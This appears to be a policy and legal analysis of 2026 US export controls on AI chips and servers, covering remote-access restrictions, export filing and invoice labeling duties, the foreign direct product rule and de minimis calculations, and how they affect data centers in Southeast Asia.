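The government's case for the new end-use control is that renting a chip gives a company much the same computing power as owning it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), says that the rule brings remote access into line with the existing controls on physical shipments, and credits the Treasury Department and the National Security Council with writing it. According to the rule, rented computing power could train models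 that help to develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. The argument seems strong if one already accepts the headquarters test, because it makes little sense to stop a Chinese company's subsidiary from buying 1,000 H100s in Malaysia and then let it rent the same chips from another company there.

The requirement for the five countries is harder to defend. Singapore has long been in Country Group A:6, one of the US government's own lists of partners. *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026) quotes a government spokesperson who said that Singapore does not condone companies using their ties to the country to get around other countries' laws. *S’pore studying US chip export restrictions, seeking ‘trusted access’ for legitimate businesses* (Ng, 2026) reports that Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, is seeking this access.

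*Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) says the US crackdown could end Southeast Asia's data center boom. Experts interviewed for CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia’s AI ambitions* (2026) also expect damage to the region's reputation, although the article says the region's governments have a chance to toughen their oversight.

BIS's exclusion for American companies suggests that it worries more about who owns a data center than about where it is. If so, it is odd that the rule covers a Japanese or German operator in Singapore. Gayed welcomes the exclusion because it favors American companies over foreign competitors, and those competitors would object to it for roughly the same reason. The government could reply that it can supervise US-headquartered companies much more easily than foreign ones.

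In comments on the 2022 controls, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace the American products that the rules kept out of the market. BIS said it shared the concern about controls that disadvantage American companies, but it extended the controls to more countries in the same document.

The threshold of 12,000,000 can be criticized as too low or too high. It is low by the standards of the largest AI companies, which train models on tens of thousands of chips or more. But DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported that it trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, a version of the H100 made for China with about the same TPP. That took a little under two months. With 757 H100s, just below the threshold, the same job would take about five months. A lower threshold would cover more training of this kind, but it would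 also bring many smaller cloud contracts into the licensing system.

Operators also object to how BIS treats earlier data center deployments. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about their legal status "significant but contestable". An operator that rented servers to a Chinese company in 2025 could cite BIS's 2009 and 2014 opinions, in which the agency said it did not control such services. That operator will probably think it unfair to have to get a license for an existing contract or face restrictions later, even if BIS has the power to require it.

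BIS gave companies little time to adjust. In 2023 it delayed most changes by 30 days. Commenters had asked for longer, but BIS had refused a six-month delay because Chinese buyers could have used the time to stockpile. The 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS put it on public display, with a conditional 30-day allowance for goods already on their way. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, which leaves it 29 days to act on them before the deadline for existing data centers.

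## Labeling shipments and tracking items abroad

Once the exporter knows the server's code and has the authority to ship the server, it must put the code on the export filing, which US officials see, and on the commercial invoice, which the foreign buyer sees. Neither document goes with the server beyond that buyer, so a company that resells the server or builds its parts into another machine has to determine for itself how the EAR applies.

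### The export filing

Exporters report most shipments of goods through the government's Automated Export System (AES). Each report names the parties and gives the item's ECCN, description, quantity, value and license authority. The Census Bureau compiles trade statistics from these reports, and the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) uses them for export control. BIS's *Export Clearance Requirements and Authorities* (October 2025 text) requires a filing for any shipment of goods that needs a license, whatever the value. It also requires one for almost anything on the Commerce Control List going to China, Russia or Venezuela. The threshold for most other shipments is $2,500, which an AI server easily exceeds.

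The export filing normally carries only the five-character ECCN, so an encrypted storage device and a server with eight H100s could both appear as 5A002. In the 2023 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) warned that officials might stop a shipment to ask whether the product was 5A002.a or 5A002.z. BIS also wanted to find .z shipments in the data. It adopted a practice already used for firearms, in which exporters who used the Automated Export System for their conventional arms reports typed the paragraph letter at the start of the description. Section 758.1(g)(5) now requires ".z" as the first text in the commodity description for all nine .z entries.

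For the server with eight H100s, the relevant part of the filing could look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| ECCN | 5A002 |
| License authority | The BIS license number |
| Commodity description | .z Server with encryption and eight AI accelerators |

The rule requires only ".z", so the filing doesn't have to give the tier. An exporter who enters ".z.1.a" still starts with the required text and gives officials more information. An exporter using a license must also match the item description on the license exactly. The easiest way to satisfy both rules is probably to start the description on the license application with ".z" too. Loose 3A090 chips and 4A090 computers don't need the prefix, since their five-character classification numbers already identify them.

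BIS estimated that a filing takes three minutes and expected no increase, because exporters already had to fill in the description. The estimate seems fair for the typing, but it omits the work of classifying the product.

Some approved companies may file up to five days after a shipment leaves. BIS can refuse this privilege for items that need a license, or that it controls for reasons other than anti-terrorism and encryption. All .z items are controlled for regional stability, so their exporters should expect to file before departure. Whoever files is responsible for the report's accuracy, unless they can show that they reasonably relied on information from others.

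### The commercial invoice

Section 758.6 requires the exporter to put the classification on the invoice for 3A090, 4A090 and the .z paragraphs of the seven hardware entries. BIS wanted foreign manufacturers to know when they had received one of these products, because the foreign direct product rule refers to the same codes. A sufficient invoice line would be:

*1 rack server with encryption and eight AI accelerators. ECCN: 5A002.z*

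The invoice must also carry the destination control statement, which appears on invoices for most goods on the Commerce Control List. It warns the buyer not to resell the goods or send them to another country, even as part of another product, without US approval or another legal basis.

For a loose chip, the exporter must also give the paragraph. The November 2024 version of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Destination control statement and other information furnished to consignees* required exporters to state 3A090.a or .b. The current text also includes .c, for high-bandwidth memory, which BIS added through *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024). BIS does not require exporters to state the tier of a .z item, but the buyer of a 5A002.z server may need it to check a license exception, so exporters would do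 better to print the full code.

Exporters do not have to put the .z classification on the invoice for software under 5D002.z and 5D992.z, because companies usually deliver software electronically. Electronic exports do not need an AES filing either. BIS still encourages exporters to put the classification on the invoice, but a customer who downloads a program may never see it.

The latest revision seems to have left these duties in place. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security did not amend part 758, which contains both sections.

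### After the server arrives

With the prefix, BIS can count .z shipments by destination, and an official can pick out a fast server among many ordinary 5A002 products. But the exporter supplies the label, so if it has miscalculated a chip's TPP, the paperwork may look normal. Officials can inspect the goods, order a technical appraisal and take samples, but they cannot do this for every shipment.

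For some sales to China, BIS's January 2026 rule (Federal Register, 2026) requires independent testing of every shipment in addition to a label. The recipient must also screen its customers to prevent unauthorized remote access. A .z code is not relevant to this screening because it describes the server, not the people who will use it.

The code also doesn't reveal the buyer's ultimate parent, or change if a data center takes on new customers. BIS relies on other duties to cover these gaps. Nobody may deliver a licensed server outside the country of a recipient named on the license and in the filing, unless BIS agrees or events beyond the carrier's control force the change. If a carrier has to unload the server in another country for which the server would need a license, the exporter must report this to BIS within ten days and ask what to do with the server.

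Moving an item within a country may also require a license or a license exception. BIS treats sending a server to a repair shop, or even to another company's warehouse, as a transfer to a new end user. It rejected a commenter's argument, made about the 2022 controls, that a repair company is not an "end user" because it only works on the product for the owner. There is no transfer if a technician repairs the server at the owner's site and the owner keeps control of it. Data center operators could easily miss this distinction when they return a faulty server.

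### Servers made abroad

The filing and invoice duties apply to exports from the United States. If a Taiwanese company builds a server and ships it to Malaysia, nobody files in AES and the invoice may not mention ECCNs, but the EAR can still apply. According to BIS, a foreign-made product outside the United States can come under the regulations if it meets a foreign direct product rule or if its controlled US content exceeds the "de minimis" allowance. If neither is true, the other EAR license requirements do not apply, so the manufacturer should check this first.

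The foreign direct product rule for advanced computing, section 734.9(h), has three parts:

- **Production:** The product must be the direct product of certain US technology or software, or of a plant or major plant component that is itself such a direct product.
- **Performance:** It must meet the AI-chip thresholds. BIS replaced the 2022 catch-all wording here with the seven hardware .z paragraphs.
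- **Destination:** In 2022 this covered China and Macau. BIS extended it in 2023 to the same countries as the license requirement, and to companies headquartered in Macau or a D:5 country wherever they operate. Morrison Foerster reports that the rule now has a worldwide scope, which BIS kept when it rescinded most of the AI Diffusion Rule.

Because the EAR apply worldwide, a server can be subject to them on its way to Germany, but the sale doesn't necessarily need a license.

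The de minimis rule looks at value instead of production methods:

US content share = value of controlled US-origin parts ÷ value of the finished product

The allowance is 25 percent for most destinations and 10 percent for a few under the heaviest US sanctions. A US part counts as controlled only if it would need a license for the finished product's destination country. Certain computers and encryption parts have special rules, so the manufacturer should read section 734.4 before relying on either percentage.

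### An example from Taiwan

Suppose a company in Taiwan buys eight US-origin chips, classified under 3A090.a, for $25,000 each. It builds them into a server with encryption, which it classifies under 5A002.z.1.a, and sells the server to an independent Malaysian company for $280,000. The prices are made up. The chips need a license for Malaysia, so they all count:

8 × $25,000 ÷ $280,000 = 71 percent

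This is far above 25 percent, so the server is subject to the EAR, and the company needs a US license to ship it.

Under the 2023 controls, the same chips would not have counted in this calculation, because they did not need a license for Malaysia on AI-chip grounds. By adding Malaysia to the license requirement in November 2026, BIS also changed which foreign-made servers exceed the allowance.

Foundries in Taiwan make most of the leading American-designed AI chips, so a manufacturer cannot assume that an American brand means US-origin content. The foreign direct product rule is often the more important test, and a server could fall under it even with no US-origin parts.

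If the company also sells a $150,000 machine with only one of the chips, the US share of that machine is about 17 percent. This is within the allowance, but the foreign direct product rule may still cover the machine.

The November 2026 rule removes the de minimis allowance for the data-center uses that section 744.24 restricts. If each chip has a TPP of 16,000, about the same as an H100, 800 single-chip machines have a combined TPP of 12.8 million, which is above that section's threshold. The de minimis calculation applies to each machine separately, so all 800 would pass it. Without the change, BIS might have controlled a data center full of eight-chip servers but not one with the same chips spread over more machines.

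Morrison Foerster calls this a "see-through" provision because the US chip remains controlled when it becomes part of a foreign machine. The term fits better here than for 4A090, which a commenter also described that way.

According to the firm, a reexporter loses the allowance if there is knowledge of the prohibited use "at any point in the supply chain". The Taiwanese company probably could not find out what a distributor two steps away knows. BIS may need to explain whose knowledge counts.

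### Supplier certifications

Companies can pass some of this information along in a certificate. The Bureau of Industry and Security published a model certificate in 2022 for the advanced computing rule and adapted it in 2023 for all the foreign direct product rules. A supplier can use it to tell a buyer that a product may be subject to the EAR, and a recipient can also provide one to the exporter.

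In the example, the chip supplier could certify that the chips are subject to the EAR, and the Malaysian buyer could state where the server is going and where the buyer is headquartered. The Taiwanese company would then have a record of both statements. The certificate is not a license, and the company still has to follow up on information that contradicts it. For the data-center control, the company should also ask how the buyer will use the server and who will have access.

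Such statements can go out of date. One commenter on the supercomputer controls pointed out that a buyer can upgrade an installation after signing a statement, and that exporters might have to ask for a new one with every transaction. BIS called the statements good practice but did not expect exporters to get one from every computer user in China, only to review the information they receive in the normal course of business. That limit is reasonable but leaves a lot to the exporter's judgment.

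### Designing out US parts

Foreign manufacturers can also reduce this work by using fewer American products. Many commenters on the October 2022 rule warned that the burden might lead reexporters to design their products without US content. One added that foreign companies would also avoid American technology, software and tools, because BIS bases its jurisdiction on them. That commenter wanted BIS to limit the China-related foreign direct product rules to listed products that need a license for China.

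BIS refused to narrow the rules, but offered the invoice labels as a "tangible way" to reduce the burden. Foreign companies had asked it several times to require ECCNs on more invoices. The labels probably help, since a reseller with a 5A002.z invoice doesn't have to work out the classification from a data sheet. But they save only the work of identifying the product, so they don't help a manufacturer that drops US parts because it expects a long wait for a license.

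However, dropping US parts may achieve less than the commenters implied. A server with no US-origin content can still fall under the foreign direct product rule because its chips were made with American software or equipment. To avoid the rule, a manufacturer would need chips made without that technology, which are much harder to find than a different supplier of boards or processors.

BIS said in 2023 that it would watch for foreign manufacturers designing out US parts, but it did not estimate how much the labels would save, and the comments it summarized included no estimate of lost sales. Its later changes have probably strengthened the incentive to design out US parts. Since November 2026, even a small share of US-origin chips can bring a foreign machine under the data-center control, and the chips themselves need a license for shipment to more countries.
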